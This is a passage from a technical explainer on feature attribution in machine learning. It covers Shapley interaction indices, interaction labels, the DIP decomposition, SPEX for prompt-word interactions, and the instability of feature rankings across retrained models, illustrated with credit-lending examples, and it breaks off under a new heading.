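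Comparing scores across several inputs can hint that features interact. For exclusive-or, a first bit of 1 gets a score of 0.25 at (1, 0), where the output is 1, but −0.25 at (1, 1), where the output is 0. In a model that only adds up its inputs, marginal replacement always gives the same feature value the same score. But someone asking about a single decision has only one set of scores, and even across several inputs, a varying score doesn't show which other feature is responsible.

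### What a pair adds

The pairwise interaction of features i and j, given a set S of features already known, is

$$\delta_{ij}v(S) = v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) + v(S)$$

The interaction between features i and j is the effect of learning i when we know j, minus the effect of learning i when we don't. For exclusive-or it is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5, which is the output's whole rise above the average. For the averaging model it is 1 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.5 = 0.

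For the refused applicant in the credit model, the interaction is 30 − 45 − 50 + 60 = −5. This is smaller than the extra 20 points the model deducts for having both problems, because the comparison is with the average applicant, and someone known only to have a low income already has an even chance of that joint penalty. Oh gives the general rule that, for independent inputs, a term c·xᵢxⱼ in the model produces an interaction of c(xᵢ − μᵢ)(xⱼ − μⱼ), where μ is a feature's mean. Here that is −20 × ½ × ½ = −5. The same rule gives +5 to an applicant with a low income and no missed payment, although the model contains no bonus for that combination. A positive interaction therefore doesn't mean that the model adds points when the two features occur together.

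### Dividing the output among sets of features

With three or more features, the interaction of i and j can change with S, and larger sets can have effects of their own. Several indices extend the Shapley value to deal with this. The analyst sets a maximum set size, and the index takes the difference between the output and the average output and divides it among all sets up to that size. If the maximum is one, each index below gives the ordinary Shapley values. The indices differ in which sets they assign the effects of larger sets to.

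The Shapley–Taylor index, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020) introduced in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, gives each set below the maximum size only the effect it has when no other features are known, and assigns the rest to the sets of the maximum size. The index k-SII, from *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022), starts from the older Shapley interaction index, which averages δᵢⱼv(S) over the sets S, and adjusts the scores of smaller sets so that all the scores add up to the output. For pairs, it subtracts half of each pair's interaction from each of its members. *Faith-Shap* (2022) chooses the scores whose sums come closest to v(S) across all sets S, while matching it exactly for the empty set and the full set.

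Suppose a model outputs 1 only when four features are all present, and 0 otherwise. The scores up to pairs are as follows.

| Index | Each of the 4 features | Each of the 6 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/4 | none |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/6 |
| k-SII | −1/4 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/5 | 3/10 |

Each row adds up to 1. No single feature or pair has an effect on its own in this model, so any division of the output is partly a convention. The k-SII row could easily mislead, since every feature has a negative score even though adding a feature never lowers the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise the Shapley interaction index for inflating interactions. In this model, the index gives the six pairs a total of 2 although the output is only 1, and the negative scores in k-SII offset the excess.

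Majority voting causes a different problem. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of three features are present. If the third feature is absent, the other two must both be present for the output to be 1, so their interaction is +1. If the third is present, either of the other two is enough, so their interaction is −1. The Shapley interaction index averages these values to zero, as Dhamdhere and colleagues point out. When computed for single features and pairs, k-SII and Faith-Shap both give each feature 1/3 and each pair 0, as they would for a model that averaged the three features. Shapley–Taylor gives each feature 0 and each pair 1/3.

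Dhamdhere and colleagues regard the zeros as a failure, since the outcome of a majority vote depends on interaction between features. But Faith-Shap is meant to bring the sum of its scores as close as possible to the true outputs, and by that standard zero is correct because no pair terms would bring the sum closer. Also scoring sets of three would remove the ambiguity, but while this adds one score with three features, it adds 4,060 with thirty.

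Butler, Feng and Djurić build a similar index by applying integrated gradients twice, which divides each feature's attribution among the features. For f = 3x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the output of 3 splits into four parts of 0.75, one for each feature with itself and two for the pair. The method therefore assigns half the effect of a pure product to single features, whereas Shapley–Taylor would assign all of it to the pair. They tried the method on a house-price model for Taipei and found that three randomly chosen houses had different attributions but similar patterns of interaction. For example, distance to the metro, the number of nearby shops and latitude appeared to act together.

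Friedman's H-statistic is a global measure of how much of the joint effect of two features is interaction, and does not divide up an output. It takes the average prediction at each combination of the two features' values and calculates what share of its variance remains after subtracting the average effect of each feature alone. The share is 100% for exclusive-or and 25/350, or about 7%, for the credit model. An interaction with a small share can still change many decisions, depending on the lender's mark. At the current mark of 55, the joint penalty changes no decision, because an applicant with both problems would score only 50 without it. At a mark of 45, the penalty would change the decision for all such applicants, a quarter of the total, and the H-statistic would still be about 7%.

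### Opposite rules with the same numbers

An interaction value measures how strongly two features interact, but not in what way. Oh demonstrates this with two rules, restated here as lending policies. Half of all applicants have a guarantor, and half have collateral, independently of whether they have a guarantor.

Under the OR policy, the lender approves anyone who has a guarantor, collateral or both. For an applicant with both, v(∅) = 0.75 and v(guarantor) = v(collateral) = v(both) = 1. The guarantor's Shapley value is ½(0.25) + ½(0) = 0.125, and its interaction with collateral is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25.

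Under the AND policy, the lender approves only people who have both a guarantor and collateral, so it refuses an applicant with a guarantor but no collateral. For this applicant, v(∅) = 0.25, v(guarantor) = 0.5, and v is 0 once we know there is no collateral. The guarantor's Shapley value is again ½(0.25) + ½(0) = 0.125, and the interaction is 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25.

The two numbers for the guarantor are the same, but the applicants need different explanations. Under the OR policy, the guarantor is redundant because the collateral is enough. Under the AND policy, the guarantor has no effect because the collateral is missing, but the guarantor would matter if the applicant found some.

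### Naming how a feature acts

Oh's method separates such cases by measuring three effects of a feature i. In each, x is the case under study, z is a case from the background data, and −i stands for all features except i. The effects, averaged over many background cases, are

$$A = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x_i, z_{-i}) - f(z)\,]$$

$$B = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x) - f(x_{-i}, z_i)\,]$$

$$C = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x_{-i}, z_i) - f(z)\,]$$

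A is the standalone effect of putting the feature's actual value into an otherwise random case. B is the in-context effect, which is the local leave-one-out importance described earlier. C is the effect of the other features on their own. The difference D = B − A is the feature's interaction with all the others, and it is zero if the model just adds the feature's effect to theirs.

Oh then gives each feature one of six labels, using the first rule below that applies:

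- *Inactive*: A and B are both negligible.
- *Standalone*: A and B are about equal.
- *Reversed*: A and B have opposite signs.
- *Amplified*: B is larger than A in size.
- *Redundant*: B is smaller than A, and the remaining features by themselves reproduce at least half of the lost effect.
- *Gated*: B is smaller than A, and the remaining features do not make up for it.

For the guarantor, A is 0.25 and B is 0 under both policies. But C is +0.25 under the OR policy, because the collateral alone secures approval, and −0.25 under the AND policy, because the lack of collateral rules out approval. The guarantor is therefore redundant under the OR policy and gated under the AND policy. Both bits of the exclusive-or are amplified, with A = 0 and B = 0.5. Both of the refused applicant's problems in the credit model are also amplified; low income, for example, subtracts 15 points alone and 20 in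 context. A feature can also be reversed. In f = 2x₁ − 3x₁x₂, with inputs between 0 and 1, raising x₁ usually raises the output but lowers it when x₂ is 0.9.

The labels depend on what counts as negligible. By default, Oh ignores effects smaller than a tenth of the standard deviation of the model's outputs. He also recomputes each label on 300 resamples of the background cases and reports how often the most common label came up.

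In a random forest that predicted medical insurance charges, smoking had by far the largest effect. The interaction between smoking and body mass index added an average of $7,198 to that effect for seven smokers with an index of 30 or more, and subtracted an average of $8,804 for smokers below 30. A single score for smoking would combine this interaction with the standalone effect, so a reader would not learn that the model treats the two groups differently.

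### Do the labels name the right mechanism?

Oh tested the labels on functions with known logic, including AND, OR and the maximum of two inputs. He fitted a random forest, a gradient-boosted tree model and a neural network to noisy data from each function, then checked whether the label for one feature matched how that feature acted. For comparison, he translated two kinds of Shapley interaction values into the same labels. One was k-SII, and the other came from TreeSHAP, an algorithm that computes exact values for tree models.

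| Method | Accuracy, by variant and model |
|---|---|
| Oh's labels | 0.86–0.88 |
| k-SII, using only the feature's own score and its pair value | 0.49–0.50 |
| k-SII, adding the total attribution of all other features | 0.84–0.91 |
| k-SII, adding the identity and sign of the interacting partner | 0.91–0.94 |
| TreeSHAP, adding the total attribution of all other features | 0.77–0.81 |

Without added information, the Shapley values never distinguished redundant features from gated ones. Oh's labels correctly identified about three-quarters of the cases of each, and nearly all of the amplified, reversed and standalone cases. The comparison also shows that Oh's way of estimating the effects is not essential, because an analyst who already has k-SII values can do about as well by also checking what the other features contribute, and better if the partner is known. Oh accepts this and presents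 the labels as the main contribution.

He also reports that labels on fitted models agreed with labels on the true functions in 95% of cases. This is a weaker test of the labels, because the same rules produced both sets. It mainly shows that imperfect model fitting seldom changes a label, but agreement fell to between 60% and 70% when Oh lowered the threshold to a hundredth of a standard deviation.

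Oh tested how much a SHAP score leaves out by comparing labels and scores for random forests on four real datasets. Among features that were active and had a confident label, he looked for pairs of entries from the same dataset with SHAP values of the same sign and within 10% of each other. Between 45% and 57% of these pairs, depending on the dataset, had different labels. For example, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175 in two wines, but it acted alone in one and was amplified in the other. A classifier given only the SHAP value predicted the label correctly 37% of the time, worse than always guessing the most common label (47%).

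These results show that the labels contain information that the scores lack. Oh did not run a user study, so it is unknown whether this information helps people.

The method is slightly worse at finding which features interact than indices designed for this. On fitted models, when Oh took as many top-ranked pairs as there were true interactions, 86–91% of them were correct, compared with 94–95% for k-SII and 91% for TreeSHAP. When there are many features, he screens them first to avoid testing every pair. The labels don't identify which feature another interacts with, so the label for a gated guarantor would not include collateral.

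### Interaction and dependence can cancel out

The methods so far describe what a model does with its inputs. A researcher may instead want to know how features work together to predict an outcome in the world. Correlation between the features then matters too, and it can completely hide an interaction.

König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, give this example. Let

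$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + \sqrt6\,X_1X_2$$

where X₁ and X₂ are standard normal with correlation 0.5. The two features together explain all of the variance of Y, which is 10.5. Either feature alone explains 5.25. The leave-one-out importance of each, in the LOCO version, is therefore 10.5 − 5.25 = 5.25.

If the features were independent and the outcome were a multiple of their sum, Y = √5.25·(X₁ + X₂), the explained variance would be exactly the same for each feature and for the pair. So no score calculated only from these explained variances, whether leave-one-out or Shapley, can distinguish the two situations.

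König and colleagues' solution is a decomposition called DIP, for "disentangling interactions and dependencies". It starts by finding the best prediction that merely adds a function of X₁ to a function of X₂, g₁(X₁) + g₂(X₂). The part of the best overall prediction that remains is the pure interaction, h. The leave-one-out importance of X₁ then splits into three parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_1])}_{\text{standalone}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(h)}_{\text{interaction}} - \underbrace{\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[g_1\mid X_2]) + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[g_2\mid X_1]) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g_1,g_2)\bigr]}_{\text{dependence}}$$

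In the example, the standalone part is 5.25. The interaction adds 2.7 and the dependence subtracts 0.74 + 1.96 = 2.7, so the two effects cancel out even though both are substantial.

The variance terms in the dependence part measure how well each feature can substitute for the other, so they always reduce the leave-one-out score. The covariance can raise or lower it. König and colleagues illustrate this with students who earn 4 exam points for doing their homework and 2 for attending a review session. Half do the homework and half attend, but only a quarter of the students who did the homework attend, compared with three-quarters of the others. Attendance alone doesn't help predict points, because attenders are less likely to have done the homework, which exactly offsets the benefit of the session and leaves both attenders and non-attenders with an average of 3. Attendance becomes informative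 once we know who did the homework, and its leave-one-out importance is 0.75. All of that importance comes from dependence, since the points simply add up and the features don't interact. Attendance is useful only in combination with homework, like the noise reading in the two-instrument example.

König and colleagues applied DIP to measurements of 6,496 wines. Residual sugar had one of the highest leave-one-out scores for predicting quality, but little of that score came from its standalone contribution. Sugar makes wine denser, and sugar and density have opposite effects on quality, so the effect of each is masked unless the model has both. Citric acidity was one of the best predictors on its own but scored near zero because other features carried the same information. In Californian housing data, the high scores for longitude and latitude came mostly from interaction, as expected, since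 specifying a place requires both.

DIP's terms and Oh's labels sound similar but mean different things. Oh calls a feature redundant when the model needs only one of two inputs, as in the OR policy, even if those inputs are independent. In DIP, overlap comes from dependence in the data. DIP's interaction part is a variance, so it can never be negative, and it is positive in König and colleagues' example of an OR rule with correlated inputs. DIP therefore cannot distinguish substitution from gating. The pure interaction depends on the data as well as the function. In the example above, the product term has a variance of 7.5 but the pure interaction has only 2.7, because an additive model can reproduce much of the product when the features are correlated.

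The best possible predictions are unknown, so an analyst has to estimate them with fitted models. If the full model misses an interaction, DIP will miss it too. The decomposition also compares one feature with all the others together, so finding which other feature it interacts with requires a further analysis of pairs.

### Interactions among the words of a prompt

Language models depend heavily on combinations of words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as an example. Methods that give one score per word credit both "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, so a reader would not learn that the words are positive only as a pair. Such combinations are hard to find because there are so many candidates. A text of 100 words contains about 75 million sets of five words, and earlier interaction indices could handle only about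 20 inputs.

SPEX removes words by replacing them with a mask and records how the model's output changes. It represents the output for any set M of masked words as a sum:

$$f(M) = \sum_T (-1)^{|M\cap T|}\,F(T)$$

Each set of words T has one term, whose size is the coefficient F(T) and whose sign flips each time we mask another word in T. Exclusive-or needs only two terms in this form, a constant of ½ and a term of size ½ for the pair. An AND of two inputs needs four terms, so these coefficients differ from Shapley interactions, though a formula converts one to the other.

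SPEX relies on sparsity, the assumption that only a few coefficients are large and that these belong to small sets. It chooses masks so that the coefficients fall into groups and each measurement gives the sum of a group. If a group has just one large coefficient, the sum nearly equals that coefficient. SPEX then shifts the masks in known ways. Each shift flips the coefficient's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on which words are in its set, so the pattern of flips identifies the set. The decoding algorithm comes from error correction in telecommunications. SPEX uses three different groupings, because large coefficients that share a group in one may be separate in another. If many coefficients were large, no group in any of the groupings would have just one, and SPEX could not decode them.

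Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets, using a small sentiment classifier and a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters. They measured how well each explanation predicted the model's output when parts of the input were randomly masked. SPEX handled texts with about 1,000 inputs and predicted the output up to 20% better than methods that score words separately. On HotpotQA, where answering a question means combining facts from several articles, the interactions it found matched sentences that people had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions how much this match proves, because the annotators had marked a flat list of sentences rather than combinations. It also notes that SPEX's tests cover only a handful of datasets.

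SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model to explain one output with 100 inputs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number of runs about tenfold by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a set of three words matters, the pairs within it usually matter too. They run the model on randomly masked texts and train gradient-boosted decision trees to predict its output from the pattern of masks. Analysing the trees takes little computation, so the method reads the coefficients from them, and about 200 are enough. On four datasets, including one that pairs images with captions, the explanations were about 15% to 25% more faithful than those of LASSO, which here fits one coefficient per input.

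A random mask hides about half the words, so these scores measure how well an explanation predicts the model's response to heavily damaged text. These inputs are again unrealistic, and an explanation that predicts the responses to them well may still describe poorly how the model processes an intact sentence.

The evidence for hierarchy is also limited. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues took 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task and used SPEX to find the large coefficients. When they removed one member from an important set, the smaller set was also important more than 80% of the time. Exclusive-or doesn't fit this pattern, because the two bits matter together but neither matters alone. ProxySPEX is most likely to miss this kind of interaction, because its decision trees choose each split for its immediate benefit, and splitting on one bit has no benefit until the tree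 has split on the other.

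## Can any ranking of correlated features be both faithful and stable?

The methods so far explain one trained model. Training again may produce another model that predicts equally well but ranks its features differently. Suppose an outcome is X₁ + X₂ plus noise, where the features are standard normal with correlation 0.9, and two training runs give

$$f = 1.1X_1 + 0.9X_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad g = 0.9X_1 + 1.1X_2$$

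The two models have the same expected squared error, only 0.002 above that of the best possible model, which explains a variance of 3.8. But SHAP with marginal replacement ranks X₁ first for f and X₂ first for g, and both rankings are correct. Conditional replacement narrows the gap between the two scores at (1, 1) from 0.2 to 0.02 but doesn't change the order.

In the preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that no ranking can handle such cases satisfactorily. They consider global attributions, such as the average size of a feature's SHAP values over a dataset, and define three properties. A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do. It is *stable* if the same ranking applies to every model that training might produce. It is *complete* if it orders every pair of features, without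 ties.

A complete ranking must put either X₁ or X₂ first. If it is stable, it puts the same one first for both f and g. But to be faithful, it must put X₁ first for f and X₂ first for g, so it cannot be both stable and faithful.

This theorem holds for any kind of model, but it adds little to its premise, which is that two models exist that rank features in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues call this premise the Rashomon property. They concede in an appendix that requiring one fixed ranking makes the problem "trivially impossible". The proof doesn't use correlation, so it would work just as well for independent features that two models ranked differently. In practice, it matters when and how often training produces models that disagree in this way.

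### When do equally good models disagree?

If two features play identical roles in the data, swapping them in a model leaves its expected error unchanged. Any model that favours one feature is therefore matched by an equally accurate model that favours the other, as with f and g. Correlation reduces the error added by favouring one of them. In the example, doing so adds 0.02(1 − ρ) to the squared error of the best model, which is a tenth as much at ρ = 0.9 as with independent features.

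Training may not produce such a twin, even though one exists. Caraker and colleagues claim that any random training procedure without a built-in preference produces both orders, each with probability one half, whenever the correlation is above zero. This claim is too strong, because their argument works only if the two features matter equally, which the claim doesn't require. One step of the argument is also informal, as they acknowledge.

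Their own experiments include exceptions. When the true coefficients were 1.5 and 0.5, the order never flipped, even at a correlation of 0.95. In data from LendingClub, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age contributed about three times as much.

Two features with identical roles in the population will still differ slightly in a finite sample. If X₁ happens to predict a little better in the lender's data, most models retrained on those data may rely more on it.

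### Boosting and the first split

Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, training each on the errors that remain after the earlier ones. When two features are nearly identical, the first tree splits on whichever fits slightly better. That split removes much of their shared signal from the remaining errors, so the other feature has less to contribute.

Caraker and colleagues turn this into a formula. The part of X₂ that X₁ can't predict has variance 1 − ρ². They assume that over T trees the first feature gets T/(2 − ρ²) splits and the other gets 1 − ρ² times as many. If attributions are proportional to splits, then

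$$\frac{\text{attribution of the first feature}}{\text{attribution of the other}} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

At ρ = 0.9 the ratio is 1/0.19, or about 5.3. With 100 trees, the first feature would get 84 splits and the other would get 16.

They then counted the splits in real boosted models, with two groups of five correlated features:

| Tree depth | Ratio at ρ = 0.3 | Ratio at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
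| Formula | 1.10 | 5.26 |
| 1 (one split per tree) | 1.28 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| 6 | 1.65 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 2.49 |

The formula's value is far too high at ρ = 0.9. In the deepest trees, most of the imbalance is already present at ρ = 0.3, so strong correlation can't be its main cause. The assumed counts are also wrong for larger groups. A hundred one-split trees make 100 splits in total, but the formula assigns 148 splits to a single group of five.

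Multiplying ρ² by 2/π (about 0.64) improves the fit for one-split trees. This is the fraction of a normally distributed feature's variance that a single split at its median captures. The correction lowers the predicted ratio at ρ = 0.9 to about 2.1. At other depths the fraction has to be fitted to the data, and at depth 10 no fraction fits well. Caraker and colleagues describe these bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions.

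For the lasso, they claim that the ratio is infinite at any positive correlation, because the lasso keeps only one feature from each correlated group. The lasso often does this with near-copies, but not always. In the example at the start of this section, a lasso with unlimited data and a moderate penalty λ (added to half the squared error) would give both features the same coefficient, 1 − λ/(1 + ρ), so the ratio would be 1 at any correlation below 1.

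Random forests train each tree on its own random sample, so the first split in one tree doesn't affect the other trees. Chance preferences should average out and the ratio should approach 1 as the number of trees grows, although trees can still favour features with many distinct values. Caraker and colleagues call this result informal and didn't test it or the lasso claim.

### How often does the order flip?

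The flip rate is roughly the share of models that rank two features in the less common order, so its maximum is about 50%. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted models on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. Two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48%. Of the 435 feature pairs, 162 had flip rates above 10%.

Part of this instability arose because each run split the data differently into training and test sets. When every run used the same split, the number of unstable pairs fell to 102. With the same split and no random sampling of rows or columns, all 50 models were identical, so no pair changed order. An analyst who changes only the random seed may therefore see perfect stability and then get a different ranking when new data arrive.

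Neural networks also gave unstable rankings, with flip rates above 10% for 87% of the pairs. SHAP estimates for networks vary with the background sample, so Caraker and colleagues also explained a single network 20 times with different samples. Only 11% of the pairs then had flip rates above 10%, so most of the instability came from training.

They also trained 20 boosted models on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable, including 40 of the 43 with at least 20 features. They introduce the 68% as the share of datasets in which the most important feature changes, but they didn't measure this in the survey, and the unstable pair could be anywhere in the ranking.

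The true share could be higher or lower than 68%, so that figure is also not clearly the conservative lower bound they take it for. They point out that 20 models would expose a pair with a true flip rate of 10% only about a third of the time. However, a pair with a true rate of 5% would look unstable 7.5% of the time. In a dataset with 30 such pairs, at least one would look unstable about 90% of the time if the pairs varied independently.

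### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose DASH, which trains M models, computes each feature's global SHAP score in each, and ranks the features by their average scores. If two features play identical roles and training favours each equally often, their averages are equal. For example, averaging the scores for f and g produces a tie.

A finite set of random models will rarely produce an exact tie, so the analyst needs a rule for declaring one. Theirs divides the average gap between two features' scores by its standard error:

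$$Z = \frac{|\bar\varphi_j - \bar\varphi_k|}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{M}}$$

Here σ̂ is the standard deviation of the gap across models. If Z is below 1.96, the usual cutoff for significance at the 5% level, the features count as tied.

Averaging worked well in simulations with a correlation of 0.9, where 25 models reduced the flip rate from 18.7% to 3.7%. It was much less effective for the two tumour measurements, whose flip rate was 45% with one model and still 30% with 25. Caraker and colleagues report 0% with 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so every average of 50 probably used the same models. By their formula, reducing this pair's flip rate to 5% would take about 120 models.

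A tie under this rule may mean only that the analyst hasn't trained enough models to find a difference. The two tumour measurements had average scores of 0.940 and 0.901. If that gap is real, five models would nearly always produce a tie, while several hundred would usually produce a ranking.

Caraker and colleagues also claim that every method produces either complete but unstable rankings or averages with ties. Ranking features alphabetically is a counterexample because it is complete and perfectly stable, although for two symmetric features it contradicts half the models.

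### What does the machine-checked proof certify?

Caraker and colleagues wrote 305 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The check shows that the conclusions follow from the premises, but it doesn't show whether the premises are true of real software.

This limitation hardly matters for the main theorem, whose only premise is that conflicting models exist. The boosting ratio needs further premises, including the split counts above and the rule that attributions are proportional to splits. On the breast cancer data, the standard deviation of attribution per split across features was 35% of the mean for one-split trees and 66% for trees of depth six. So the premises describe real boosted trees poorly, although the figure of 5.3 does follow from them.

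The formal work was still useful because it exposed two contradictions in an earlier version of the premises. Caraker and colleagues have since constructed a small artificial example in which all the premises about models hold at the same time. This shows that these premises are consistent, but it doesn't show that they are realistic.

### Explaining a decision that one model has already made

Caraker and colleagues imagine a lender that gives low income as the reason for a refusal after one training run and a high debt-to-income ratio after another. They recommend averaging over 25 models so that the lender can list both as joint reasons in the refusal notice.

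Averaging across models doesn't explain a past refusal. One model scored the applicant, and its ranking stays the same even though a different seed would have produced a different model. If the deployed model used income and ignored the debt ratio, the average might still name both, because other models used the debt ratio. The lender would then cite a factor in the notice that its system never scored, contrary to the American rules. Caraker and colleagues accept that their theorem concerns the set of possible models, not a single deployed one.

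Stability matters when the question is about more than that model. A researcher who treats the top feature as a fact about disease needs it to stay on top after retraining, and so does an auditor who judges a lender's whole procedure from one training run. Stability also matters to an applicant who acts on the stated reason and reapplies after the lender has updated the model. In a simulation with five correlated income features, the main reason given to 43% of refused applicants depended on which of 25 models the explanation came from.

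Retraining can also change the decision itself. If a lender approved everyone with an output above zero, f and g would give opposite decisions to about 1.5% of applicants. For those applicants, this is a more serious problem than an unstable explanation. Attributions for f alone wouldn't reveal the disagreement, so the lender would have to run both models to find it.

### Attributions that leave the local effect open

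An attribution can be faithful to one fixed model and still not answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers users who want to know how changing one feature would affect the output, for instance whether a higher income would help.

Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. "Complete" here means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the background data, not that the method ranks every pair. "Linear" means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP with conditional replacement is not linear when inputs are correlated, since it gave X₂ a score of 0.45 for f = X₁. Integrated gradients and SHAP with marginal replacement have both properties, so Caraker and colleagues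 misreport the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist.

For example, two models might score applicants only by years in their current job. Model A starts at 40 points and adds 2 per year. Model B also starts at 40, but adds 3 per year for the first four years and subtracts 2 for each year after that. An applicant with five years gets 50 from both. With a baseline of zero years, any complete method assigns job tenure 10 points in both models. But a sixth year would raise the applicant's score by 2 in model A and lower it by 2 in model B.

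Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any pair of local behaviours, under three conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value.
- Some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

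The class then contains a model with any chosen local behaviour and any chosen attribution. Now consider a test that looks only at the attribution and guesses which of two behaviours the model has. Let its specificity be the chance of recognising the first behaviour and its sensitivity the chance of recognising the second, each for the least favourable model. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

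A coin toss achieves one half for each, so no such test can guarantee better results than guessing.

To test whether this problem extends beyond the worst case to models trained on real data, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions could predict the direction of the effect or its size (large or not). SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but on images no method was clearly better than guessing. For small enough changes, the gradient provably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature, because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline.

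These results show that a user shouldn't read the sign of a SHAP score as advice. They don't show that SHAP fails at its own task, which is to divide the difference between an output and an average output among the features. To find the effect of changing an input, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model on the changed input. In the credit model from the first section, low income had an attribution of −17.5, but changing it to a high income would raise the applicant's score from 30 to 70.

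### A decisive feature with a score of zero

Huang and Marques-Silva object to Shapley scores themselves. Their 2024 result, as Caraker and colleagues summarise it, is that SHAP can misrank features when the inputs are Boolean (true or false).

In a small lending model, for example, an applicant with a guarantor always scores 60. Without a guarantor, a homeowner scores 70 and a renter 30. The four kinds of applicant are equally common, and we want to explain the score of a homeowner with a guarantor.

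The average score is 55. Knowing only about the guarantor, we expect 60, and knowing only about the home, we expect 65. Knowing both, the score is 60. The Shapley values are therefore

$$\phi_{\text{guarantor}} = \tfrac12(60-55)+\tfrac12(60-65) = 0$$

$$\phi_{\text{home}} = \tfrac12(65-55)+\tfrac12(60-60) = 5$$

A guarantor alone fixes the score at 60, whether or not the applicant owns a home. But the home gets all the credit and the guarantor gets none. A logical definition of relevance avoids this by counting a feature as relevant only if it belongs to some smallest set of inputs that guarantees the output. Here, the only such set contains just the guarantor.

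A defender of Shapley values can reply that they measure how each piece of information moves the expected score. By that standard, the guarantor's value of zero is correct because its effects of +5 and −5 cancel. But zero is a poor explanation. Oh's labels would describe the guarantor as *reversed*, which is more useful here.

The logical definition requires a guarantee over every possible input, so a single counterexample, even an applicant who could never exist, may add another feature to the explanation. It also doesn't measure how much a feature changes the score.

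### Grouping features and reporting ties

If the order within a correlated pair is arbitrary, the analyst can score the pair as a unit. A grouped Shapley calculation treats the pair as one player, adding or removing both features together. At (1, 1), the pair gets a score of 2 for both f and g. Because both replacement values come from the same person, the calculation avoids unrealistic combinations within the pair, but it can still produce them between the pair and other features.

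The analyst must still decide how to compute a group's total. For f = X₁ − X₂ with a correlation of 0.9 between the inputs, adding the average sizes of the two marginal scores gives 1.60. Treating the pair as one player gives an average size of 0.36, because the two contributions mostly cancel. The first total measures how much the model uses the two inputs, and the second measures how far the pair moves the output. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting a group's total score, so a reader needs to know which total is being reported.

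The groups also depend on the threshold above which features count as correlated. The general procedure uses 0.5, but the analysis of a German credit dataset used 0.3. A lower threshold can merge features that an applicant would consider quite different.

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) seems to offer a mathematical argument for grouping features. It covers self-attributing neural networks, which compute a prediction as a sum of contributions that also serve as its attributions. It proves that when features are "correlated", models with one contribution per feature must make errors that models with suitable groups can avoid.

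The simplest case is the product x₁x₂, where both inputs are 1 and removing an input sets it to 0. Adding either input alone to an empty case leaves the output at 0, but adding both raises it to 1. If the inputs have separate contributions a and b, the total error over these cases is

$$|a| + |b| + |1-a-b| \ge 1$$

Giving the pair a single contribution of 1, counted only when both inputs are present, reduces the error to zero. The theorem concerns a sum of two larger products that share some features. In You and colleagues' calculations, the minimum error grew exponentially with the number of features. They also prove that, for any polynomial, one group per term is enough to eliminate the error.

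This theorem calls features "correlated" when the function multiplies them together, which is interaction rather than statistical dependence. It therefore supports grouping features that interact, which may not be the ones that are statistically correlated. If income interacts with missed payments but is correlated with savings, the theorem supports grouping income with missed payments rather than with savings.

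The theorem also shows only that suitable groups exist. You et al. train a system to find up to 20 groups for each input, with a fifth of the features in each group, and use an existing network to make a prediction from each group. They report lower errors than earlier self-attributing networks on image and text tasks. A user can see how much each group contributed, but not how the network combined the features inside it.

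Reporting a tie is reasonable when the question is what similar models tend to rely on, but it can mislead someone affected by a particular model. Caraker and colleagues recommend disclosing that the features in an unstable group are "interchangeable contributors". This is nearly true of f, whose coefficients are 1.1 and 0.9, but it would be false of a lasso model that kept income and dropped the debt ratio, because an applicant who paid off debts would gain nothing. The lender should give such an applicant the deployed model's own scores and could add that a retrained model might rank the two features differently. Caraker and colleagues suggest much the same for engineers debugging a deployed model, who would see the average alongside the model's own scores, with a warning that those scores are unstable.

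## Which features does two-stage screening find, and which does it miss?

Searching for interactions takes a lot of computation because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of features. Two hundred features form 19,900 pairs. If an analyst first ranks the features by a score that is quick to compute and keeps the top 12, only 66 pairs remain. However, the second stage of this two-stage screening can't recover a feature that the first stage dropped, so the results depend heavily on the score used in the first stage.

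### Oh's two stages

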